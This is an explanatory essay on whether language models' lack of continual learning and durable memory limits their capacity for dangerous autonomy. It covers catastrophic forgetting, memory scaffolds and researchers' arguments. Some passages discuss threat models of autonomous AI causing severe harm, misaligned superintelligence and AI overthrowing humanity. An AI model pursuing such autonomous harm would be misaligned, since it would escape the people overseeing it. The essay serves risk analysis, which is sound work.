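# Lack of continual learning and persistent memory as a limit on AI danger

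## How a deployed language model learns and remembers

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing what one already knows. Most language models in use today largely lack it. Training sets the numbers inside a model, developers fix those numbers before release, and nothing a user types changes them afterward. Some writers on AI risk argue that a system that cannot learn on the job cannot build up skill, adapt to surprises or carry out a long project, and so will stay short of dangerous autonomy, the ability to cause severe harm through a long course of action that no human steers. Judging that argument requires knowing where a language model keeps what it knows, because a deployed system can often remember things even though using it does not change the numbers inside the model.

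### Weights, context and the end of a session

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The computation uses billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, each of which sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The output is a distribution p(next token | c, θ), where c is the text in front of the model and θ is the whole set of weights. Training starts with random weights and runs an enormous amount of text through the network, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to make the actual next tokens more probable. Further training, partly on human ratings of the model's answers, turns the result into an assistant. Once the developer deploys the model, θ no longer changes, which is what people mean by frozen weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*,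 a magazine explainer from January 2026, points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

The remaining term, c, is the content of the context window, which is the text and other input that a model can attend to at one time. According to the AI company Anthropic, the window in its coding tool Claude Code holds the user's instructions, the files the tool has read, its own earlier responses and some material the user never sees. If a programmer tells Claude Code that a project uses the package manager pnpm instead of the more common npm, the correction becomes part of c, and the model uses the right commands for the rest of the session. This kind of improvement, which comes from material in the window and leaves θ unchanged, is called in-context learning. When the programmer opens a new session the next morning, it begins with a fresh context window,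 according to Anthropic. Because θ has not changed and c no longer contains the correction, the model is as likely to use npm as it was the first time.

The remedy is to save the correction and have software load it back into the model's context. This is one job of the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools, files and a loop in which to act. In that loop, the model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model proposes the next action. A model in such a loop is called an agent. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts traditional language models, which are static after training, with agents that can store what they encounter and use it later. It adds that developers still typically build agents as static systems too.

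Claude Code has two such stores: CLAUDE.md files, where users write standing instructions, and auto memory, where the model writes its own notes. The scaffold loads both at the start of every conversation. Anthropic advises users to add a line to CLAUDE.md in situations like the pnpm case, when they are typing a correction they already typed last session. Both stores reach the model as ordinary context, so the model tends to follow them but isn't guaranteed to. When a session grows long, the scaffold replaces the context with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, which can leave out an instruction that the user gave only in passing.

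### Catastrophic forgetting

The main technical obstacle to the tidier solution, letting the correction change the weights, is that training on one task can undo what a network learned from another. Researchers have known this since the end of the 1980s, and a network with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires the output 2 when the input is (1, 1), and the weights (1, 1) achieve that. Task B requires the output 3 when the input is (1, 0). If the network then trains on task B alone, only w₁ affects the answer because x₂ is zero, so training raises w₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network now gets task B right, but its output on task A is 3 + 1 = 4. This damage produced no error during training because there were no examples of A. The weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, and training that alternates between the two examples converges on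 them.

In the classic experiment, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve a one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it got them all right, and then on the 17 sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five trials of the new sums, correct answers on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network could not answer any of the old sums correctly. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget more gradually. For example, when volunteers learned to pair the nonsense syllable "dax" with one adjective and then with another, their memory of the first pairing faded slowly.

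*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that in 1986, before these results, Hinton and colleagues suggested forgetting would be milder because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. French attributes the forgetting to the single set of weights that all the tasks share. This makes the problem hard to avoid, because sharing weights also lets a network generalise from one case to another. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved, so lack of capacity is not the basic problem.

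Modern language models also forget old tasks when they are trained on new ones. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with two million parameters on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, then on addition modulo 1000. Training on each new task wiped out accuracy on the earlier ones, unless it mixed in examples of the old tasks. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters. In a closer analysis of models of up to 1.4 billion, it finds that the damage is concentrated in the numbers used to score tokens that seldom occur in the new text. A model can therefore keep performing well on everything its new training text covers while getting worse at other things, much as performance on task A declined unobserved in the two-weight network.

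These difficulties reflect a general design problem, usually called the stability–plasticity dilemma. Stability is the ability to keep what was learned, plasticity is the ability to learn something new, and increasing one often reduces the other. In the toy network, fixing w₁ preserves task A but makes task B impossible to learn. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that preventing forgetting would not be enough, partly because methods that reduce it often impair new learning. They also cite work in which networks trained on a long sequence of tasks lost much of their ability to learn anything new.

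Researchers disagree about how deep the dilemma goes. Marek and colleagues argue that it depends on whether the training objective gives any weight to old material and whether the network has spare capacity. They took small models trained on a mix of English and Spanish, and trained them further on Spanish with a penalty for drifting from their earlier outputs. A model that had seen 20 tokens of text per parameter got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity, and could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. This is good evidence that the trade-off isn't inevitable. But it may still arise in practice, because developers who want a model that is cheap to run make it small and train it for a very long time, on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter according to the same paper.

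Developers responded by avoiding training on new material alone. Van de Ven and colleagues report that even joint training on old and new data often gives disappointing results, and that industry practitioners tend to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically, despite the expense. Transformer describes language models the same way, but that claim is too strong, because developers can also continue training an existing model with some older data mixed in. Marek and colleagues say this kind of fine-tuning is common practice because training from scratch is so expensive. In either case, developers usually update the weights by training on a large batch of material they have chosen, then leave the weights unchanged until the next batch. Forgetting is one reason for this. Another is that a model that updated itself on every user's feedback would let hostile users train it, and Transformer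 suggests that even well-meaning users would eventually erode its original training.

### What counts as continual learning

For deployed systems a workable definition is short: an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. That is close to a yes-or-no matter, and the bar is low. How *effective* a continual learner it is depends on three further things:

- constancy: how large a share of its experience leads to an update, and how promptly;
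- efficiency: how much useful knowledge or ability it gains from each experience;
- retention: whether it keeps its earlier abilities as it updates.

Van de Ven and colleagues use the older academic definition of continual learning, which is incremental learning from a stream of data whose character changes over time. A laboratory network that learns one pair of handwritten digits after another meets this definition even if it is never deployed. The newer definition's reference to deployment matters for assessing danger because developers do much of their safety testing before release.

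The definition doesn't specify where the update goes. Neither does the formal version in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), where a learner has parameters θ and a persistent state s at each step, and uses new experience to change θ, s or both. Five parts of a language-model agent can take such updates.

| Part | Example of an update |
|---|---|
| Weights | A developer trains the model on records of last week's work |
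| Context window | The transcript of one task stays in view during the next |
| Memory banks | The agent saves a note that the project uses pnpm |
| Scaffold | The agent rewrites its own loop so that tests run before every commit |
| Tools | The agent writes a file converter and keeps it for later jobs |

According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), there is still no systematic answer to which knowledge a system should store in its parameters, which it should keep in memory, and which it should use once in context and discard.

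Continual learning is easily confused with persistent memory, long context windows and sample efficiency. Persistent memory is any record that outlasts a session and can affect later behaviour. An agent that can search a company handbook has persistent memory, but it learns nothing lasting from its work if nothing that happens in use ever changes the handbook. A long context window lets a model attend to more at once, though longer contexts take more computation, and it doesn't determine what is kept afterwards. Sample efficiency is how much a system gains from each example. It is one part of effective continual learning but can occur without the rest. For example, a model that picks up a new format from two examples in its prompt is very sample-efficient, but it has to learn the format again in the next session.

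### Three borderline cases

A model with frozen weights that keeps notes and rereads them at the start of every session meets the definition of a continual learner. Claude Code with auto memory switched on works roughly this way. Its constancy is moderate, because it saves notes only in some sessions. It learns simple facts very efficiently, and one mention of pnpm is enough. Its retention is good in that a note cannot overwrite anything in the network, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index, whichever comes first, load at the start of a conversation. The detailed notes are in separate files that the model has to open when it needs them. A note does stop the npm mistake from recurring, which contradicts Transformer's conclusion that such a system cannot actually learn from its mistakes. Transformer compares the system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new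 memories and tattoos clues on himself. That comparison is more convincing for abilities that are hard to put into a note.

A model that its developer retrains every month is harder to classify. Each version is frozen while in service, so no single version learns anything lasting in its weights. But if the training material for the next version includes records of how people used the last one, the service as a whole does learn from deployment. It seems fair to call the service a continual learner with poor constancy, because a lesson from the second of the month takes weeks to have any effect. If the new training material has nothing to do with the model's use, the monthly release is ordinary product development, and the model has learned nothing from being deployed.

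The third case is a model with a very long context window that is cleared when the work ends. The model may learn a great deal within the window, and whether that learning counts as persistent depends on how long it is needed. If the window can hold a project of several months, the lessons last for the whole project, and the difference from permanent learning may hardly matter during that time. But the model starts the next project without those lessons. Clearing the window leaves the model's original abilities intact, unlike catastrophic forgetting, which makes a model worse at something it could do before.

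A model that changes its own weights does not necessarily retain what it learns. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a preprint in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited some of its own weights and improved on mathematics problems. Every session started again from the original weights, so the gains, unlike the diary's contents, did not carry over.

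Each of the three criteria is a matter of degree, so the property as a whole is too. The same model, with the same weights, can have more or less of it depending on its instruction files and memory setting. With auto memory off and no instruction files, Claude Code carries nothing from one session to the next. If the user maintains a CLAUDE.md file, corrections persist, but a person has to notice what needs correcting and write it down. With auto memory on, the model does some of this itself, but the notes stay on one machine, so a copy of the model running elsewhere gains nothing from them.

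## The argument from frozen weights to limited danger

Fixed weights do not by themselves make a model safe. Getting from "it does not learn from use" to "it is not very dangerous" takes several more claims. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Deployed models do not learn durably from experience.
2. Context, notes, retrieval (searching a store of documents and placing the hits in the context window) and periodic retraining do not make up for this.
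3. Dangerous autonomy requires such learning.
4. The lack will last.

The conclusion is that current systems, and others built like them, will stay short of dangerous autonomy.

### What happens when a premise fails

The argument's first two premises are that the weights of today's AI systems are frozen and that the workarounds don't make up for this. Together they imply that today's systems have neither durable learning nor a substitute for it. If dangerous autonomy requires durable learning, this limits how dangerous today's systems can be. If future systems will lack it too, the same limit will apply to them.

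Each of these assumptions supports a different step of the argument. If deployed models did learn durably from use, the argument's starting premise would be false. If notes and retraining are good enough substitutes for such learning, an agent can learn what it needs even if its weights stay frozen forever. If a system can be dangerously autonomous without learning on the job, the argument fails even for today's models with poor memory. And if models will soon learn durably from use, the argument may be right about today's models but gives no reassurance about next year's. None of these failures would show that the systems are dangerous, since they might fall short for some other reason, such as poor planning.

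The argument must also use "learning" in the same sense throughout. It works only if dangerous projects require a kind of learning that notes can't provide. Suppose an agent is three weeks into a project. If autonomy only requires it to know which approaches it has already tried, a workaround such as a text file is enough. If autonomy requires it to master an unfamiliar craft as an apprentice would, notes may well be inadequate, but then someone has to show that a harmful project needs a craft the model did not learn in training.

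The claim about frozen weights is the least controversial of the four. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, presents it as how developers work today. Most of the dispute is about whether the workarounds are good enough.

Many researchers are betting that models can learn continually even with frozen weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of context management, which means controlling what text a fixed network is given. An online essay, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, predicts that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models make better use of their notes and some have learned to ignore irrelevant ones.

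Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks real understanding has to be in the weights. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. A student who spends weeks on the same books gradually comes to understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first, because her brain changes as she reads, whereas the model uses the same weights for every token it produces.

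Nobody has run this experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges. One commenter replied that a model could write itself better explanations and build on those. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning this deep, because models already know so much from training. That doubt applies to danger too, since a system with enough built-in knowledge may have little left to learn after deployment.

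### Four conclusions that people run together

Writers who agree that models do not learn on the job go on to draw quite different conclusions:

- **Limited economic value:** firms cannot use the models as they use employees.
- **Later arrival:** artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, is further off than enthusiasts expect.
- **Limited ability:** there are important things the models cannot do.
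- **Limited danger:** the models cannot cause severe harm on their own.

One of these claims can be true without the others, though they are easy to confuse. An employer wants an editor who will know the company's taste after six months, whereas someone with a harmful aim may need a system to succeed only once. A model can therefore disappoint as an employee and still be dangerous. A later arrival gives people more time to prepare for AGI but does not make AGI itself any safer. Limited ability implies limited danger only if the harm depends on the missing ability, which is the argument's third premise.

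Even the claim about economic value is disputed. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who holds that language models stuck at roughly their current level, without continual learning, would still have a transformational impact.

### Patel's saxophone lesson

The best-known case for taking the lack of continual learning seriously is *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. By his own estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours by June 2025 trying to build small language-model tools to help produce the podcast. He wanted them to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips to post online, and write essays with him passage by passage. These tasks are short and self-contained, with language as both input and output, so they should suit a language model perfectly, but he rated the models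 five out of ten. The bigger problem for him was that they didn't improve, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked.

Patel explains the difference with a saxophone lesson. A child learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. In his hypothetical, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. After each failure, the teacher improves the instructions and calls in another student. Patel says no child would ever learn this way, however good the instructions became. Each new session with a frozen model is like a new student, and the instructions are like the system prompt, the standing text that a developer puts at the start of the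 context.

The analogy is convincing for skills that people cannot put into words, but weaker when the model already has the skill and lacks only local facts. A professional saxophonist who reads that a band plays the bridge twice can use that information without practising.

Patel also considers alternatives to a better prompt. Developers can fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, training it further by rewarding its successful attempts. But somebody has to build a practice environment for each part of the job, and his editors improved without one. He thinks it is possible but very hard for a smarter model to invent its own practice problems.

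Models can learn within a session, up to a point. When he co-writes an essay, the model's early suggestions are bad, but once he has rewritten a paragraph himself and shown it the result, it can start making good ones. When the session ends, the model loses what it learned about his style. Compacting a session into a summary can also lose important context. In his experience, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

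Patel's conclusions from this are mostly about jobs and dates. He thinks that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gives a 50% chance that AI will learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expects actual AGI within a decade or two and attributes the slow adoption of AI to missing capabilities rather than the time firms take to absorb new technology.

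In his essay, he still calls misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people and with the wrong goals) "a totally plausible outcome" for 2028, and says that preparing for it makes sense. He also expects a model that can learn on the job to become much more powerful than a human worker, because its copies could pool what they learned in every job at once.

### The reply that Patel built poor tools

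Some readers blamed Patel's methods. *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* (Miessler, 2025) responds to the same examples, which Patel had repeated on another podcast. Daniel Miessler writes that the AI enthusiasts he knows spend a hundred hours using AI every week or two and have well over 10,000 hours of experience. When a model forgets a user's preferences after every session, he sees this as a sign that the user keeps opening a new chatbot and ignoring the memory features.

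He is right about the preferences, at least the ones a person can write down. But he does not address the saxophone example, because a memory file tells the next student what went wrong without giving that student any practice. His figure of 10,000 hours also partly supports Patel's complaint, because if people need thousands of hours to get good work out of a model, the people are doing much of the learning.

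Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more damaging reply in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't made this easy. Current AIs judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he sees both as shrinking differences of degree.

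He also thought that the lack of learning was not what held models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025 they could not match a human software engineer who had three hours to work, usually because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused. If that diagnosis is right, models could become far more capable with frozen weights as developers fix those other weaknesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed with most of Patel's essay and disagreed seriously only about how soon continual learning would come.

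### Frozen skills, interns and a 15-year-old

Bouchard (2025) made a more sweeping argument in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, posted in November 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. The essay, originally published as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data, not a large collection of slowly acquired skills. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

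The main example is AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large set of human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. Bouchard deliberately overestimates how much a human professional practises, assuming 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. That makes about 23 years of practice, so the human still learns more than 2,500 times faster.

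Bouchard adds that a match of five games in one sitting favours the program, while a hundred games over a month would favour a human, who could study its habits and exploit them. Some leading players guessed that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because opponents were learning its habits in this way, since the top league was small enough for the same people to meet it repeatedly.

This is the closest the sceptical essays come to giving a reason why dangerous autonomy might require learning. A system that tries to do harm has opponents who will adapt to it. But the example also implies that a frozen system is most dangerous in a short contest, before anyone has had time to study it. The ratio of 2,500 to one is less useful here because it comes from training a network for one game, and doesn't measure how quickly a trained language model picks up something new from its context.

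The essay is also not mainly about frozen weights, despite its first title. In the discussion below the essay, Bouchard explains that even a system that learned continually would fall short, because it would learn too slowly and generalise too poorly.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, lists the lack of continual learning as one defect among several. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says nobody would hire today's agents as interns because they aren't intelligent enough, they can't use computers well, and "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He expects fixing these problems to take about a decade.

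Karpathy compares the context window to what a person accumulates during a waking day. Sleep seems to distil some of this into the brain's connections, but language models have no equivalent step. His complaint goes beyond forgetting between sessions, because the models were also slow to adapt to code they could see. He had recently written a small chatbot program in an unusual style, with his own method for keeping eight processors in step, and the coding models kept trying to restore the standard method. In a comment on Karpathy's interview, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that agents able to replace employees would not arrive in 2025, but pointed out that good coding agents already had.

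Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that a human is not an AGI in the usual sense. He said people start with a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning to fill the gap. He pictures a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, and he expects its release to involve a period of trial and error. He also thinks people may have better learning machinery than current models, because they learn mathematics and programming so well even though evolution had no time to prepare them for either. He still does not play down the risk, and told Patel that the whole problem with AGI is its power.

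### Who concludes that the danger is limited

Few named writers conclude from the lack of continual learning that AI poses limited danger. The table shows what the main participants think follows from the weaknesses of current models.

| | Limited value | Later AGI | Limited ability | Limited danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bouchard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not claimed |
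| Karpathy | Yes, as employees | Yes | Yes | Not claimed |
| Sutskever | Not claimed | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Byrnes | Not claimed | Uncertain | Yes | Probably for language models, not for their successors |

The conclusion that frozen weights limit AI's danger appears mostly in casual online discussion and in the writing of people who reject it. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes a popular objection to worrying about AI: language models can never become AGI, AGI needs a new paradigm, and therefore it is too far off to worry about. Alexander does not attribute the objection to anyone specific. It is broader than the argument from frozen weights, since continual learning is only one of the things a new paradigm might supply.

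Alexander disputes the inference that needing a breakthrough means waiting a long time for one. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which says that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next one is T/(T + t). That gives even odds of a breakthrough within T years and a one-in-four chance within T/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there would be a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there would be a 25% chance within about five years. The rule is crude, and nobody should put much trust in the exact figures, but it does show that a necessary breakthrough could come soon.

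Byrnes's position differs most from both sides. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to come from a very different design, which he calls brain-like AGI, so he is more relaxed about current models but no less worried about the future. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he wrote that 10 or 20 years would be more than enough time to invent and scale up the missing techniques, and that the world was "extremely not ready" for the result. The introduction to a 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* notes how friendly and willing to accept correction Claude Code has been, but Byrnes still gives a high probability of catastrophe from the next kind of AI.

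The closest thing to an explicit claim of limited danger is a comment by Byrnes on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He had long believed, for many reasons, that language models were worse than other possible designs, but until the month before he hadn't really considered whether they might be powerful enough to overthrow humanity anyway. He still thought it wouldn't happen, but he wasn't confident enough to argue against preparing for it.

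## The claim that general ability must come from ongoing experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton claim that the highest levels of ability can only come from an agent's own experience. This is a stronger claim than Patel and Karpathy's, who treat learning on the job as something today's models happen to lack. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. Silver led DeepMind's work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. If they are right, a model that learns from human writing and is then frozen can only become so capable, which may also limit the harm it can do.

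### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human data is running out as a source of improvement. Strong models have already used most of the data that could improve them, or soon will, and that data doesn't contain undiscovered theorems and technologies. Agents therefore need data that improves as they improve, which they can get by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

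A health assistant illustrates the proposal. A chatbot answers a question about sleep and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. The proposed agent would instead have one long, continuous stream of experience. It would read data from the user's watch for months, change its advice as it found out what worked, and take steps with no immediate benefit for the sake of a later gain. It would also act outside conversation, for example by running code or operating a computer.

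Silver and Sutton's agent would also get its rewards from the world. Developers often train chatbots on human ratings, where an expert judges advice before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton think this restricts an agent to ideas that the rater can already appreciate. Their assistant's reward would instead depend on measurements such as resting heart rate and hours slept. People could still provide rewards by reporting consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good. To keep the agent useful to its user, a second neural network would translate a goal like "improve my fitness" into a combination of measurements, and would adjust over time based on the user's satisfaction.

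The agent would also reason differently from models that think in text, which copy human ways of thinking, including the mistakes. Silver and Sutton write that an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the real world could have corrected it. They want agents to predict the results of their own actions and check those predictions, possibly reasoning in a form other than human language.

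None of this strictly requires the weights to change after release. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton write that an agent can adapt by any means, for example by updating its weights or adapting in context. By that standard, a frozen model that improves over a long session is learning from experience. They also think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation.

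### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton was much harsher on language models when speaking for himself in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Patel. He said language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen. Patel replied that a model will predict how a user is likely to respond if you ask it to. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said it would not be surprised if the user did something else, because nothing in it would change as a result.

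Sutton also argued that language models have no goal, and so no way of telling a right answer from a wrong one. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so an agent can test whatever beliefs it starts with. Sutton thinks ordinary conversation gives a language model no such test. Patel pointed to models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which do seem to have the goal of solving the problem. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematics is more like computation, and that an agent has to learn about the empirical world from the consequences of its actions.

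That concession weakens the objection considerably. "No goal" is a fair description of training on text, but developers now also reward models for getting results. Silver and Sutton's own paper describes coding systems that learn by running their code and seeing what happens. The point about surprise is correct for a model's weights but not for its behaviour within a session. As Patel noted, a model working on a maths problem can notice that its approach is failing and try another.

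Patel also asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton's answer drew on his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which observes that AI methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but in practice it always has been, perhaps because researchers get attached to it. His answer is a forecast about which approach will win, and it gives no reason why a language model could not learn from experience.

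His technical answer to another problem was more persuasive. The reward for founding a company may arrive ten years later, so how could an agent learn anything in the meantime? Sutton's solution is temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will turn out from its current situation s. After each step it calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a founder's chance of success rises from 10% to 15% when the first big customer signs. If success is worth 1, no money has come in yet and there is no discounting, then δ = 0 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The agent can reinforce whatever led to the signing immediately, without waiting for the sale of the company. But this only helps if the estimates are roughly right, and getting them right takes some knowledge of how companies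 succeed and fail.

### The big world argument

Sutton has a more general reason for thinking that learning can never stop, which he calls the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview with him and his former student, he argues that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and an approximation that suits one part of the world will be poor in another. Nobody can know in advance which part an agent will end up in, so the agent has to keep learning when it gets there.

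Suppose 1,000 offices each have their own ten conventions, and an agent has room for 500 facts. However long it trains before release, it can know at most 5% of the 10,000 conventions. An agent that can learn after it arrives at an office needs room for only ten. A fixed system therefore can't know everything it will need, so some learning has to happen on the spot. But ten conventions fit easily in a text file, and Sutton's own examples in the Patel interview, such as what particular colleagues like, are mostly things a person could write down.

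Khurram Javed offers a harder case. Some people lose their internal sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk at all. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A written reminder to look at their feet would not replace those years of practice. If an autonomous system had to adapt to something this unfamiliar, the big world argument would be strong. But the example doesn't show that harmful projects usually require such adaptation. Imperfect behaviour doesn't make an agent harmless either, since on Sutton's account all agents, including people, behave imperfectly.

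Sutton and Javed also doubt that developers can get around the problem by simulating the world. One interviewer pointed out that the newest self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers build the simulator, find where it differs from real roads and fix it, so the engineers are the ones learning from experience. He wants the agent to build and correct its own simulator.

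### Domains that can't be replayed

In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel turned the case for experience into a more specific claim about which skills developers can train. He thought models had improved much more slowly at using a computer than at coding. This was puzzling because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with results a computer can check, and computer use seems to qualify. For example, a program can check whether an item was ordered.

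Patel suggests that one reason is that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run it many times in parallel from the same starting point. For a coding task, a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of the software and try to add the same feature. They can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Developers can build copies of common websites and applications, but this takes a lot of work. Patel expects fast progress on computer use once AI can build the copies itself.

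He doesn't see how anyone could do the same for starting a business, winning court cases or getting a candidate elected. The results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election to find out which speech mattered. If a tactic raises the chance of winning a case from 50% to 55%, a researcher needs about 1,600 trials with it and 1,600 without it to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. A simulator might produce that many in an afternoon, but a litigator can't repeat a real case thousands of times.

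Patel concludes that the most valuable information appears only when people use a model for real work. He estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving models, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve them. It is like giving a brilliant graduate student more and more case studies but never an internship. He also wants the lessons from this work stored in the weights, because a store of temporary activity that grew with every user would become unmanageable, and because compressing experience helps people generalise.

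The weakness in current training is real, but deployment alone doesn't solve it. A deployed model can't repeat an election any more than a model in training can, so a model that needs thousands of attempts would still learn very little from one campaign. Patel recognises this, and says that such domains demand much greater sample efficiency. A model with that efficiency might learn enough from the campaign within its context window, without any change to its weights. The claim that useful data appears only in deployment is also too strong, because there are extensive records of past trials and elections, although these omit much of what the participants knew.

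The danger depends largely on which skills an attacker needs. If Patel is right, frozen models should be relatively weak at running a political movement over several years. But breaking into a computer system is much easier to practise, because a developer can copy the software and let thousands of agents attack it.

### Why experience would have to continue after release

Even if experience matters, it doesn't follow that frozen weights limit danger, because reinforcement learning before release is experience too. AlphaZero, one of the best examples of what Silver and Sutton want from experience, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and discovered strategies that changed how people play. Once trained, it could beat the best opponents with a fixed network, so it didn't need to learn during the match.

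Chess is an easy case because its rules don't change and the simulator contains the whole game. The argument about danger requires a project where practice beforehand isn't enough and the agent can't learn the rest from its context.

According to Patel's essay, the leading labs are betting that their models can learn the rest. They train models on huge numbers of tasks in thousands of practice environments, hoping to produce a general ability to cope with mistakes and learn from new information. Training may be very inefficient (Patel says models need about a million times as much data as people), but developers can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. If an employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a future context window could hold all six months of that experience.

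Patel calls this an open empirical question and leans towards doubt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told him that a model may get worse on contexts longer than those it was trained on. Patel wonders how practice on short office tasks could teach a model to build a company if that practice doesn't even carry over to longer tasks. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, since it was about context length and developers can train on longer contexts. Direct tests of learning within a session are better evidence than either man's intuition.

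### The imitation-learner objection

Byrnes gives a more fundamental reason for doubt in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He uses "continual learning" to mean something like the learning AlphaZero did over millions of games, or that a person does over twenty years in a new career, where each change is permanent and later changes build on it. He writes that no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a 35-year-old expert.

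He asks readers to imagine a program that starts with random weights and gets better at the video game Breakout over a million steps. Researchers show a transformer the program's whole history and train it to predict each next move. Then they freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to keep improving as the program did. The program improved by changing its weights, so the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes using only temporary activity in a fixed network.

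Byrnes says an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this, because it would discover the program's learning algorithm and run it. A real transformer can only find the weights that give the closest match. He accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of learning in context. But for millions of steps, he thinks the only practical method is to run a real learning algorithm that changes real weights, and a system that does this is no longer learning by imitation. Similarly, a language model may be good at imitating Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, without being able to imitate the learning in between.

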